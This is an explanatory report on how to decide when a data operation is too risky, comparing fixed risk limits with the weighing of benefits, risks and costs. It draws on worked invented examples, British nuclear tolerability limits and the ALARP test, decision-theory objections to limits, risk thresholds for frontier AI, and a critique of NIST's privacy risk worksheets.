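# How much risk is too much for a data operation: fixed limits and the weighing of benefits, risks and costs

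## What acceptable risk means in decision analysis

Organisations that handle data about people often assess the risk before they start. A hospital about to share patient records, for example, might write an impact assessment, which sets out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. European law requires one for some projects, and in the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards, offers worksheets for preparing one. It is much less settled what the organisation should do with the result. It might drop any project whose risk passes a fixed level, or go ahead with any project whose benefits are large enough. In *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, Balsa (2023) examined NIST's worksheets for an answer to "how much risk is too much?" and found that they give no guidance on when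 a project is too risky to pursue at all.

A data operation is any collection, combination, use, sharing or publication of data about people (European law says "processing"). It is risky when it could harm those people or others, but nobody can be sure beforehand whether it will. In 2006 the internet company AOL released logs of what people had typed into its search engine, and two *New York Times* journalists identified several of the searchers. Working out whom a supposedly anonymous record describes is called re-identification. Balsa thinks a better assessment might have foreseen the re-identification, but that its consequences would have been far harder to foresee. The journalists asked the searchers for permission before publishing, but somebody else might not have. People who heard about the case, including those who had never used AOL, may also have searched more cautiously afterwards,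 a harm that nobody knows how to measure.

Sources use different vocabulary. In this report, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Benefit is the good that the operation does, whoever receives it. Cost is what it takes to run the operation and its safeguards, such as the salary of the person who vets access requests. It excludes harms, such as a patient losing a job over a leaked diagnosis. A limit is a fixed level of risk above which the organisation rejects an operation whatever its benefits. Engineers and regulators also call it a "threshold" or a "risk acceptance criterion". Weighing means deciding by comparing benefits with risks and costs, with no fixed limit.

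In its simplest form, weighing is a subtraction:

expected net benefit = benefit − cost − (probability of harm × size of harm)

Set the left side to zero, solve for the probability, and the result is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = (benefit − cost) ÷ size of harm

The operation does more good than harm on average only if the chance of harm is lower than that.

### One dataset, three ways to share it

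In an invented example, a health agency holds patient records that researchers want. If the records leak or someone re-identifies the patients, the harm comes to $10 million. The agency could publish all the records. It could restrict access, so that researchers apply, sign a contract and work on a secure server. Or it could publish synthetic data, artificial records generated to copy the statistical patterns of the real ones. Showing researchers less lowers the chance of harm, but it also lowers the benefit because they can learn less.

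| Option | Benefit | Cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Expected net benefit | Break-even probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full release | 400 | 50 | 5% | 500 | −150 | 3.5% |
| Restricted access | 300 | 100 | 1% | 100 | +100 | 2% |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 60 | 0.1% | 10 | +130 | 1.4% |

Suppose nobody has thought of synthetic data yet. Full release is worse than doing nothing, which has a net of zero, because its 5% chance of harm is above its break-even probability of 3.5%. Restricted access has a 1% chance of a ten-million-dollar harm. That is half its break-even probability, and the agency comes out 100 ahead on average, so the risk is worth taking.

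Then a statistician proposes synthetic data, with a net gain of 130. Restricted access still has the same benefit, cost and 1% chance of harm, and it is still better than doing nothing. But the 1% risk is no longer acceptable, because synthetic data offers a larger net gain with a tenth of the chance of harm. The agency should now reject restricted access.

This rule is a special case of expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. The person choosing gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how desirable they find it. For each option, they multiply each outcome's utility by the probability that the option leads to it and add up the products, then choose the option with the highest total. The utilities come from preferences between gambles. In the encyclopedia's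 example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This theory reduces to expected net benefit when utility is proportional to money, which it often isn't. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls probability times consequence an "insufficient" definition of risk because a risk-averse person gives extreme outcomes more weight than an average does. If the agency treats a catastrophic loss of 10,000 as if it were 20,000, the net value of restricted access falls to 0, while that of synthetic data falls only to 120.

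A second complication, which matters more for data about people, is that a utility scale describes only one person's preferences. Two travellers can rank the three cities in the same order, and be indifferent to the same lottery, while one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their utilities can't be added or compared without further assumptions. In the health agency's table, the benefit goes largely to researchers and the harm to patients. Putting both in dollars and subtracting assumes that a dollar gained by one person makes up for a dollar lost by another, which may be reasonable but is an assumption about fairness.

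### Why no single number fits

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Keeney and Derby, 1980), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later published as the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), starts from the lesson of the third option. It treats every question about acceptable risk as a decision problem, meaning a choice between alternatives. In this account, people accept options, each with some risk, benefit and cost, rather than risks by themselves. Accepting an option does not mean being happy with its risk. The agency that chose restricted access in the morning could still have wished for something safer than 1%.

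The best option depends on the alternatives, values and beliefs that go into the choice, so a change in any of them can change the answer. The statistician's proposal changed the alternatives. The agency's values would change if it decided to count a leaked diagnosis as twice as bad. Its beliefs would change if an expert persuaded it that the chance of harm from synthetic data is 0.5%. The net for synthetic data would then fall to 90, and restricted access would again be the best option, despite its 1% risk. Fischhoff and colleagues conclude from this that no "single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk for a society.

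That conclusion rules out a single limit for all decisions, but not a limit that a regulator sets for one kind of operation, where the options and the stakes are much alike from case to case. A limit may also have practical advantages, such as being easy to check, even if following it does not always lead to the best option. Industrial safety regulators have used fixed limits on the risk of death, and their critics have objected on grounds close to those of the 1980 study.

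If no number will do the job, a society still needs some way of choosing. Fischhoff and colleagues sort the existing ways into three.

The first is professional judgment, in which technical experts devise the solution. A statistician might look at a dataset, remove some columns and declare it fit to publish. Experts are quick and know facts that others don't, but knowing how a re-identification attack works does not make them an authority on how much exposure patients should accept for the sake of research. According to the 1980 study, even the most knowledgeable experts may also have an incomplete understanding of a new and intricate hazard, and laypeople may know things the experts have missed. For example, a patient in a small town may know much better than the statistician who would recognise whom.

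The second way is to rely on precedent, which the authors call "bootstrapping". For example, an agency might argue that it has published similar files for ten years without trouble, or that the risk is smaller than others people already live with. But the past may be a poor guide. People who lived with a risk may not have known about it or had any other choice, and a record of old decisions contains nothing about options nobody had thought of at the time. Balsa notes that people who misuse personal data have every reason to hide what they use and what they combine it with, which makes it hard to trace a harm back to the release that made it possible. The agency may therefore have seen no trouble in ten years only because nobody traced a harm back to its files.

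The third, formal analysis, uses theory-based procedures to model a problem and calculate the best decision, as in the table above. Its great advantage is that the assumptions are written down, so others can challenge them. Its weaknesses are that it needs numbers that may not exist and that its results can look more objective than they are. Fischhoff and colleagues call the search for an objective method "doomed to failure" and say that it may blind the searchers to the values they are assuming.

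The five rated the approaches against seven objectives, among them logical soundness, practicality, openness to evaluation and political acceptability. None was infallible. Each emphasises some features of the problem at the expense of others, and so favours certain interests and solutions. The choice of method is therefore political, even when a board leaves the matter to its statistician or a spreadsheet. The five advise using several methods together, repeating an analysis as criticism comes in, and involving the public constructively. This is sensible, but it gives little help to an official who has to meet a deadline when the three methods disagree.

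### The judgments inside a calculation

Of the three approaches, formal analysis comes closest to answering Balsa's question with an explicit yes or no, so it matters how far anyone can trust it. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (Fischhoff, 2015), a review in *Science*, examines the judgments analysts have to make. In any such analysis, the analyst breaks a complex system into manageable parts and calculates how the parts might perform together. According to the review, the analyst makes ethical judgments when setting the terms of the analysis and scientific judgments when carrying it out.

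The health agency's table contains both ethical and scientific judgments. Counting the harm to patients as a sum of money was an ethical judgment, and so was leaving out the people who might stop telling their doctors things after hearing of a leak. The 1% figure for restricted access was a scientific judgment. So was setting the system's boundary at the agency's own server, even though a researcher might later combine its output with a file from elsewhere.

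The question an analyst sets out to answer can change the result, even when the facts are the same. Fischhoff lists four questions that analyses address: how large the risks of a single technology are, which risks merit the most attention, which technology carries the least risk per unit of benefit, and whether a technology's expected benefits are acceptable given its risks and other costs. If the harm in the example is halved to 5,000, synthetic data still has by far the least expected harm per unit of benefit, 5 against 200. But restricted access now has the highest expected net benefit, 150 against 135 for synthetic data and 100 for full release. An organisation that only asks which of its risks merit the most attention gets a ranked list of things to work on, with no cutoff beyond which a risk is unacceptable. The third of NIST's four worksheets produces such a list.

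Precise estimates matter more when the options are close. The analysis assumes a 0.1% chance of harm from synthetic data, and restricted access becomes the better option if that chance is above 0.4%. For personal data, an analyst probably couldn't tell those two figures apart. Balsa stresses that there are no actuarial models of privacy harm, so analysts must estimate each likelihood from scratch. The case against full release is much stronger, because restricted access is better unless the harm is below 3,750, well under half the assumed figure. A rough analysis can therefore be good enough to rule out one option but not to choose between the remaining two.

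Balsa similarly quotes the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch, who say that when a risk is very large or negligible, the comparison with the benefit is obvious and precision is unnecessary. But negligible risks can add up, which Balsa calls risk accretion. If a hundred organisations each run an operation with a 0.1% chance of harming the same group of people, and the chances are independent, the group faces a nearly 10% chance of being harmed by at least one of them, even though each organisation could correctly assess its own risk as negligible.

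Paté-Cornell, an engineer who works on quantitative methods, is more confident that analysts can keep their values out of the estimates. Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should rest on facts and be independent of the decision maker's preferences, which belong to the later stage of managing the risk. When statistics are missing, an analyst can still assign Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of belief based on all the available evidence, including test results, data from similar systems and expert opinion. Purely verbal assessments are worse, because they tend to mix facts with feelings and do not allow a rational comparison of one risk with another.

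Fischhoff and colleagues agree that separating facts from values makes these debates much clearer, but think a clean separation is often impossible, because people's values shape which facts they look for and how they interpret them. The two positions are perhaps closer than they look, and the disagreement depends a lot on the subject. For the heat shield of a spacecraft, one of Paté-Cornell's examples, everyone agrees on what failure is, and the analyst can concentrate on how likely it is. With a file of patient records, people disagree about what counts as a failure, such as whether it is a harm if a stranger learns a patient's diagnosis and does nothing with it. The analyst has to answer that question before assigning a probability, and no further evidence about the file will settle it. Estimating probabilities as independently as possible is still good advice, but it can't keep values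 out of this earlier choice.

### Who decides and who is harmed

So far the example has counted all of the harm, whoever suffers it. Suppose instead that the agency counts only its own losses. If it bears a tenth of the harm, through fines, legal fees and lost business, and the patients bear the rest, the harm it counts falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The expected net benefit is then 300 for full release, 190 for restricted access and 139 for synthetic data.

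The agency picks full release. For everyone taken together, that option still has a net value of −150, because the patients bear an expected harm of 450 that the agency's figures leave out. The order of the options has reversed completely, although the facts about the file are the same. This can happen even if everyone in the agency is honest and calculates correctly. On these numbers, the agency would have to bear more than three-eighths of the harm before it gave up full release, and more than two-thirds before it chose synthetic data.

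Balsa argues that this is a real danger wherever organisations assess themselves. Privacy harms may never become costs for the organisation that causes them, and a company with a strong enough market position can leave others to bear most of them. It may also find it cheaper to reduce its own share of the costs than to reduce the harm, for example by spending on public relations instead of privacy. Sometimes the people at risk are not in the data. Clearview, which collected photographs from social media and the web to build facial recognition, was criticised mainly for collecting them, but its technology could also seriously harm people whose pictures it never collected, when someone later uses it on them. Timing makes the problem worse, since the benefits often arrive at once and the harms, if they come, years later.

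The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson use a three-party model that distinguishes those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* applies the model to nuclear power. The first two of the model's seven questions are to what extent the exposed people benefit from their exposure and whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair. Neither is easy to express in probabilities. Asking them in the health agency's case would show, as the table does not, that a patient whose disease the researchers are studying may gain from the release, while a patient with some other condition takes the same risk without benefiting.

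Fischhoff, in a later article also called *Acceptable Risk*, separates two tests for regulating a technology. A logically defensible decision has to consider all the technology's consequences, benefits as well as risks. An ethically defensible one has to consider what happens to individuals as well as to society as a whole. In the example, synthetic data passes the first test because it has the highest total, but the second cannot be judged until someone finds out who gets the 200 and who would suffer the 10,000.

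The case for a limit also changes when the decision-maker bears only part of the harm. Suppose a regulator forbids any release of patient records with more than a 2% chance of harm, and the agency still bears only a tenth of the harm. Full release is now illegal, so the agency chooses restricted access, which is worth 190 to it, over synthetic data, which is worth 139. The net benefit to everyone together is 100. This is less than the 130 that an agency counting all the harm would have reached, but far better than the −150 from full release. However, the limit can also block a beneficial release. Suppose full release of another file, with the same cost and the same 5% chance of harm, would bring a benefit of 900, perhaps by speeding up the search for a treatment. Its expected net benefit is 350 with all the harm counted, but the 2% rule forbids it.

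## Fixed limits on the risk of death in industrial safety

Regulators of dangerous industries have used limits like that 2% rule for decades, and the best-known ones come from British nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations was tolerable. Many experts thought the numbers too difficult for the public, but HSE published them in 1988 and revised the document in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry.

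The revised version, HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), contains three tests. The regulator must refuse a risk altogether if it is too great, and no further precaution is necessary if it is small enough. The operator must reduce any risk between the two as far as is practicable, given the benefits of running the plant and the cost of making it safer. HSE calls risks in this middle region "tolerable", a weaker word than "acceptable". People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is, while those who tolerate one put up with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further when possible.

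For a member of the public, the upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and the lower one is 1 in 1,000,000. Each figure measures the risk to one person, who is usually hypothetical. In *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), this person might live on the site boundary or have habits that bring the highest exposure to radiation, so real neighbours should face less risk. ONR has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 people or more, because a plant could pose a tiny risk to each neighbour and still kill many of them at once.

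### Where the numbers came from

HSE justified its figures largely by comparison with risks that people already ran. The table sets those comparisons beside the boundaries.

| Chance of death in a year | HSE's comparison | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in risky industries such as mining | Upper limit for workers |
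| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents, averaged over the population | Upper limit for the public |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the safest industries | Upper limit for the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Gas fire or explosion at home | Broadly acceptable below this |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Lightning | |

Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time, and most people kept using the roads. HSE also put the chance that a 20-year-old man would die of any cause within a year at about 1 in 1,100, so a plant at the upper limit would raise his risk by roughly a tenth.

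This is an argument from precedent, and it has the weaknesses that the 1980 study found in such arguments. HSE recognised some of them, warning that people may view two hazards differently even when the chance of death is the same, because they dread some hazards more than others and have more choice about some. People have more choice about driving, for example, than about living beside a reactor that somebody else decided to build. HSE observed that people want risks they have little choice about to be very low compared with those they take on themselves.

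Other regulators mostly copied existing limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, reviewed limits in aviation, shipping, nuclear power and other industries, and found that few regulators seem to have derived theirs from a systematic comparison of costs and benefits. Many limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in 1,000,000 a year. They agree much less about disasters. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Differences in what people value probably can't explain a 100,000-fold gap.

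### What happens above the limit

A strict limit would stop an operation whatever its benefits, but most of the British limits are less strict. A few are law, such as the limits on radiation doses for workers. The rest are guidance for ONR's inspectors, and no law requires a risk to be "tolerable". An operator whose plant exceeds a non-statutory limit has to make a much stronger case for continuing, but can keep running the plant by showing that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term and producing a clear plan to reduce it later. Some storage sites hold so much radioactive material that shutting down the plant would not reduce the risk. Inspectors give priority to plants that exceed a limit, and may close them or restrict what they do.

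ONR does not use this framework for security. It thinks threats from intelligent adversaries, who act to a plan, are harder to estimate numerically than many safety risks. This is a problem for applying the limits to personal data, where the harm often comes from somebody who sets out to identify people or steal a file.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

In the middle region, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This duty is the legal part of the framework, and it applies at every level of risk, including below 1 in 1,000,000.

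The "reasonably practicable" test goes back to an English mining case of 1949, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and held that an employer may leave the risk alone only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to it. The courts have never given authoritative guidance on what counts as grossly disproportionate. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has no formula either, but for high risks it starts from a factor of 10, a figure taken from evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry.

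An invented example shows how much that factor matters. Two hundred people live near a plant, and each faces a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying each year because of it. A new filter would halve that risk, a reduction of 1 in 40,000 a year for each person, for the 40 years the plant has left to run.

deaths prevented = 200 people × 40 years × 1/40,000 = 0.2

If preventing one death is worth £2 million, the filter's safety benefit is £400,000, and an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to that amount. With a factor of 10, the operator has to buy the filter unless it costs more than £4 million. The operator would therefore have to buy a £1.5 million filter, even though the ordinary comparison would reject it.

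The upper limit doesn't affect this decision, because the plant is in the tolerable region with or without the filter. ONR says most nuclear activities fall in this region. So even in a field famous for its limits, most decisions involve weighing safety against cost, with extra weight given to safety.

The extra weight is now in dispute. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister, describes the usual practice as a factor that falls from 10 at the upper boundary to 1 at the lower one, and objects that the case law behind it is inconsistent. In 2011 Lord Mance, a UK Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute, according to *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* (Nail, 2025), but lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts. In *Building our nuclear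 nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define the term in legislation, aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

### From a chance of death to a design rule

Nobody can measure a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death at a plant's fence. Inspectors can check a radiation dose, so ONR converts one into the other. It assumes that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is, and that each sievert (the unit of dose) adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying from it. The dose that matches the lower boundary is then:

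0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year

By the same conversion, the legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year for workers corresponds to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the limit of 1 millisievert for the public corresponds to a 1 in 20,000 chance.

Fingleton thinks the 0.02 millisievert figure is far too cautious. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. In one case, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters to reduce the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Fingleton says companies treat the figure as a target because arguing with the regulator costs more than adding another safety feature, even though the figure is usually defended as only the point at which inspectors stop asking for more. The regulator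 also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed much.

The comparison with natural radiation is weaker than it looks, since people receive that dose whether or not anyone builds a reactor, and the question is how much to add. The conversion from risk to dose is more open to criticism. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends the proportional model but acknowledges uncertainty about health effects at low doses, so the 0.02 figure is much less certain than the calculation makes it look. A limit on the risk from personal data would also have to convert a chance of harm into something an inspector can check in a file, and there is far less evidence for doing so.

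The British government agreed that the nuclear sector had gradually become too cautious. It announced an expert panel, due to report by June 2026, to define terms such as "broadly acceptable" for the sector. The government did not change the legal dose limits, the proportional model or HSE's framework.

### An objection from decision theory

Independence is one of the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers option A to option B. Then they learn that a coin toss will decide whether they get the option they chose or some third thing, which is the same whichever option they chose. Independence requires them to still prefer A. The third thing is equally likely either way, so it gives them no reason to switch.

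Abrahamsen and Aven (2008) showed in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* that decision-makers who follow limits may violate this axiom. The example below illustrates this but does not come from their paper.

Suppose an agency may not run any operation with more than a 1% chance of harm. Option A has a 2% chance of harm and an expected utility of 60, while option B has a 0.5% chance and an expected utility of 40. Both utilities already account for the possible harm, so A is the better choice, but the limit allows only B. Now suppose the agency must choose an option before a court rules on whether it may go ahead, and the court is equally likely to rule either way. If the court says no, there is no harm and the utility is zero.

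| Choice | Chance of harm | Expected utility | Allowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 60 | No |
| B | 0.5% | 40 | Yes |
| A, if the court agrees | 1% | 30 | Yes |
| B, if the court agrees | 0.25% | 20 | Yes |

While the court case is pending, A is exactly at the limit and no longer above it, so the agency picks A. If the court says yes, the chance of harm from A is 2% again and the agency has to switch to B. It has learned nothing new about either option, and must abandon its plan only because the event it was planning for has happened.

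Abrahamsen and Aven also examined rank-dependent utility, a looser theory than expected utility that lets people give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify. Defenders of limits might argue that this theory suits cautious people better. Limits fit it somewhat better than they fit expected utility, but they can still violate its weaker version of the independence axiom.

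The objection is strong against an organisation that sets its own limit and bears all the consequences, because it has already counted the harm in its calculation and the limit makes it disregard the result. The objection is much weaker against a regulator, because a regulator's limit restricts people whose calculations it has reason to distrust, and need not express anybody's preferences. A speed limit also stops some careful drivers from making a reasonable choice on an empty road, but few people think this alone decides whether speed limits are justified.

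### When someone else bears the harm

If the main reason for a limit is that the decision-maker bears only part of the harm, it matters who sets it. Yet under the rules for Norway's offshore oil industry, as Vatn describes them in *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem*, each company must define its own unacceptable probabilities and choose the events they apply to. A company might decide that nobody on a platform should face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, a figure that some defend because most people already run a risk of about that size. It might also limit the chance that an accident blocks every escape route within an hour. Vatn, an engineer who favours combining limits with decision analysis, thinks that companies often set these figures rather arbitrarily and that the figures do not reflect real preferences.

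The arrangement keeps responsibility with the company that runs the platform, which is sensible for finding and controlling hazards but much less so for setting limits. The health agency in the invented example bears a tenth of the harm from a leak, so full release breaks even for the agency at a 35% chance of harm, but at 3.5% for everyone combined. An agency that chose its own limit could settle on 10%, believe it was being careful, and publish the full records at a 5% risk. The regulator's 2% limit would have allowed only restricted access.

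Adding the "reasonably practicable" test would require the agency to reduce the risk further. Moving from restricted access to synthetic data cuts the expected harm by 90, from 100 to 10. The sacrifice is 60, because the synthetic records are worth 100 less to researchers but cost 40 less to provide. Since the sacrifice is smaller than the reduction in harm, the agency has to switch to synthetic data, which is the best of its three options. A stricter limit of 0.5% would also have made the agency switch, but if nobody had thought of synthetic data, it would have stopped the agency from sharing anything.

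Limits can also take account of benefits. Ditlevsen's *Decision modeling and acceptance criteria* treats the owner of a hazardous plant and the public as two decision-makers. The owner wants the largest net gain. The public also has an interest in the owner's success, but it usually values a life at considerably more than the insurance compensation for a death. Ditlevsen uses this difference to work out the highest ratio of expected loss to expected gain that the public should allow the owner.

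A much simplified version fits the health agency. The total harm is ten times the agency's own loss, so the regulator could require that the agency's expected loss be no more than a tenth of its gain (benefit minus cost). For full release, the loss is 50 and the gain is 350, a ratio of about a seventh, so the regulator refuses. For the other file, which might speed up the search for a treatment, the loss is also 50 but the gain is 850, a ratio of about a seventeenth, so the regulator allows a release that the flat 2% rule would forbid. This rule gives the same result as weighing the gain against all the harm. But the regulator has to know the benefit, which the agency has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

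A flat limit requires only an estimate of the risk, although that estimate can be manipulated too. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have estimated it. A limit set in advance makes this harder, but it also gives companies a stronger motive to produce a low estimate, so a regulator may have to check the estimates or make its own.

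The regulator may not be the right body to choose the number either. Fingleton argues that the government should define what is tolerable, because this is a judgment about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear activity, and regulators have made it only because ministers did not. In 1992, HSE took the view that the final judgment belongs to the people who have to bear the risk, not to experts alone. Both views count against letting the operator choose the figure, though they don't help a regulator choose one.

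### Risks too small to matter

The lower boundary depends on the claim that some risks are too small to worry about. Hardly anyone changes their behaviour because of the 1 in 10,000,000 risk from lightning. ONR uses the boundary mainly to decide where to send its inspectors, and operators must still reduce risks that fall below it where reasonably practicable. Fingleton would instead have the government direct regulators to treat those risks as already low enough unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to.

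In his 1994 article, Fischhoff argues that a technology should be acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for each person it affects, not just because its risk is below some number. Some American rules, for example, allow a factory to impose a one in a million chance of death from a particular emission on someone who lives at its boundary for 70 years. Fischhoff imagines two such residents, a middle-aged employee who likes the cheap housing and short walk to work, and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory arrived. The rule treats them alike, although only the employee gets anything in return for the risk.

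Taken literally, Fischhoff's test would stop nearly every useful project, since almost all of them leave someone slightly worse off. He softens it by letting compensation make an unfair trade fair, and by not automatically banning a technology that fails. Its supporters would have to offer better terms or show why it deserves an exception. The agency would therefore owe a reason, or something in return, to patients whose disease the researchers are not studying, even if their chance of harm is low.

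The other trouble with ignoring small risks is that they add up, as Balsa describes. If each of *n* independent operations has a chance *p* of harming someone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for the earlier example of a hundred operations at 0.1% each. The total is just below 2% for twenty operations and just above it for twenty-one. A regulator that applied a 2% limit to each operation separately would approve all hundred, leaving the same people with nearly five times the risk it would allow from any single operation.

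The formula assumes that the operations do not affect one another, which is often false for data. A hospital file without dates of birth may be fairly safe until another organisation publishes a register that contains them. The total risk could then well be higher than 9.5%.

Radiation protection allows for exposure to several sources. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, but the UK Health Security Agency recommends planning for no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from any single new source. Someone exposed to three such sources would still be under the limit. This works because doses have a common unit and can be added. The risks of most data operations have no such unit, and nobody totals the risks a person faces from all the files that hold their data.

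### Limits for advanced AI

Since 2024, several groups have tried to apply these limits to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Koessler and colleagues suggest limits such as a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a system to do a stated amount of economic damage. They think estimates of such risks are still too unreliable to decide anything alone, so companies should use the limits to help choose capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Greater benefits can justify a higher limit, but the benefits are hard to measure. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation and used company revenue as the measure of benefit, but revenue would miss much of the value of, for example, a scientific discovery made with AI. Koessler and colleagues describe two ways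 to account for the cost of safeguards. A regulator can set a higher limit where safeguards are expensive, or it can copy the British scheme, which has an upper limit that ignores cost and a region below it in which cost affects only how much further a company must reduce the risk.

AI companies have made little progress in defining how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on this measure. Many of the thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*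 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept as unsolved problems.

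## NIST's privacy worksheets and their missing limit

NIST's Privacy Risk Assessment Methodology consists of four worksheets and a catalogue of problems that data operations can cause. The current version dates from February 2019, according to NIST's *Resources* page. An American company that uses the methodology to assess a plan to share its customers' data will find no figure in it for how much risk is too much. A British nuclear inspector, by contrast, can look up the boundary and see that a 1 in 5,000 chance of death a year for a plant's neighbours is above it.

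In Worksheet 1, the organisation records what its system is for, which laws apply, which privacy goals it wants to meet or advertise, and how much privacy risk it tolerates. In Worksheet 2, it draws a data map, a diagram of the data the system collects, where they go and who handles them. It then lists each "data action" (NIST's term for a single data operation) and notes any context that could matter, such as what the public expects of the organisations involved. It scores the data actions in Worksheet 3 and chooses controls (safeguards) in Worksheet 4.

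The data map is the least controversial part of the worksheets. NIST staff told Balsa that in one pilot project, a chief executive denied that the company used a certain kind of data, and the engineers used the map to show that it did. Most of the problems are in Worksheet 3.

### A score of 152

Suppose the company behind a weather app wants to share its users' location histories with another firm. Its analyst picks out two problems from NIST's catalogue. Users might lose trust in the app when they learn where their data went, and the other firm might use the histories to discriminate, for example by refusing insurance to people who often visit a cancer clinic.

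The analyst scores the likelihood of each problem from 1 to 10, thinking of a "representative or typical" person. The analyst then scores the problem's impact on the company, also from 1 to 10, in each of four categories: fines and lawsuits, lost business, damage to its reputation, and lower staff morale. For each problem, the analyst adds the four impact scores and multiplies the sum by the likelihood, then adds the results for the two problems.

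| Problem | Likelihood | Fines and lawsuits | Lost business | Reputation | Staff morale | Total impact | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of trust | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 17 | 102 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 25 | 50 |
| Both | | | | | | | 152 |

The method gives the company no way to decide whether 152 is too much. The total also has no fixed maximum. Each problem can add up to 400 points, so a more thorough search for problems can only raise the total, and the maximum is 800 for two problems but 2,000 for five.

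The score is for setting priorities. If the app's handling of passwords scores 210 and its newsletter scores 40, the company should deal with the passwords first and the location histories next. In Worksheet 4 it might decide to blur each location to the nearest kilometre. If that lowers the two likelihoods from 6 to 4 and from 2 to 1, the total falls to 93. The blurring helps, but the company still can't tell whether it should share the blurred histories.

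Balsa points out that this gap is old. Roger Clarke, who has traced the history of privacy impact assessments, observed that they offered no way to ask whether a system should "exist at all". Hiring an outside consultant may not help, because clients rarely welcome advice to redesign a whole project from scratch.

The worksheets also leave out benefits. The weather company could share the histories with an advertiser or with a city that wants to plan better bus routes. If the likelihoods and the costs to the company are the same, both plans score 152, although most people would probably think the city's plan much more worthwhile. Balsa thinks a risky operation should go ahead only if it serves the greater good, and only after the organisation has reduced the risk as far as it viably can. This is close to the British rule for tolerable risks. NIST instead lets organisations manage the risks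 at their own discretion. As an example of where this leads, Balsa cites Facebook, which argued that Instagram's risks were "manageable" and that the app's usefulness could outweigh them, while independent research increasingly cast doubt on this.

### Why the scores do not add up

On NIST's scale, a likelihood of 6 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily three times as high. The numbers are ranks, like places in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners finished. Multiplying and adding ranks can therefore give a result that depends on which numbers the analyst happened to assign to the levels.

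NIST lets organisations use any scale they like, provided they keep to it throughout, so two analysts can rank the same problems differently without either making a mistake. Suppose a second analyst scores likelihood from 1 to 5, and gives loss of trust a 4 and discrimination a 3. This analyst agrees with the first that loss of trust is more likely, and gives the same impacts of 17 and 25. But multiplying likelihood by impact now gives 68 for loss of trust and 75 for discrimination, so discrimination becomes the more urgent problem.

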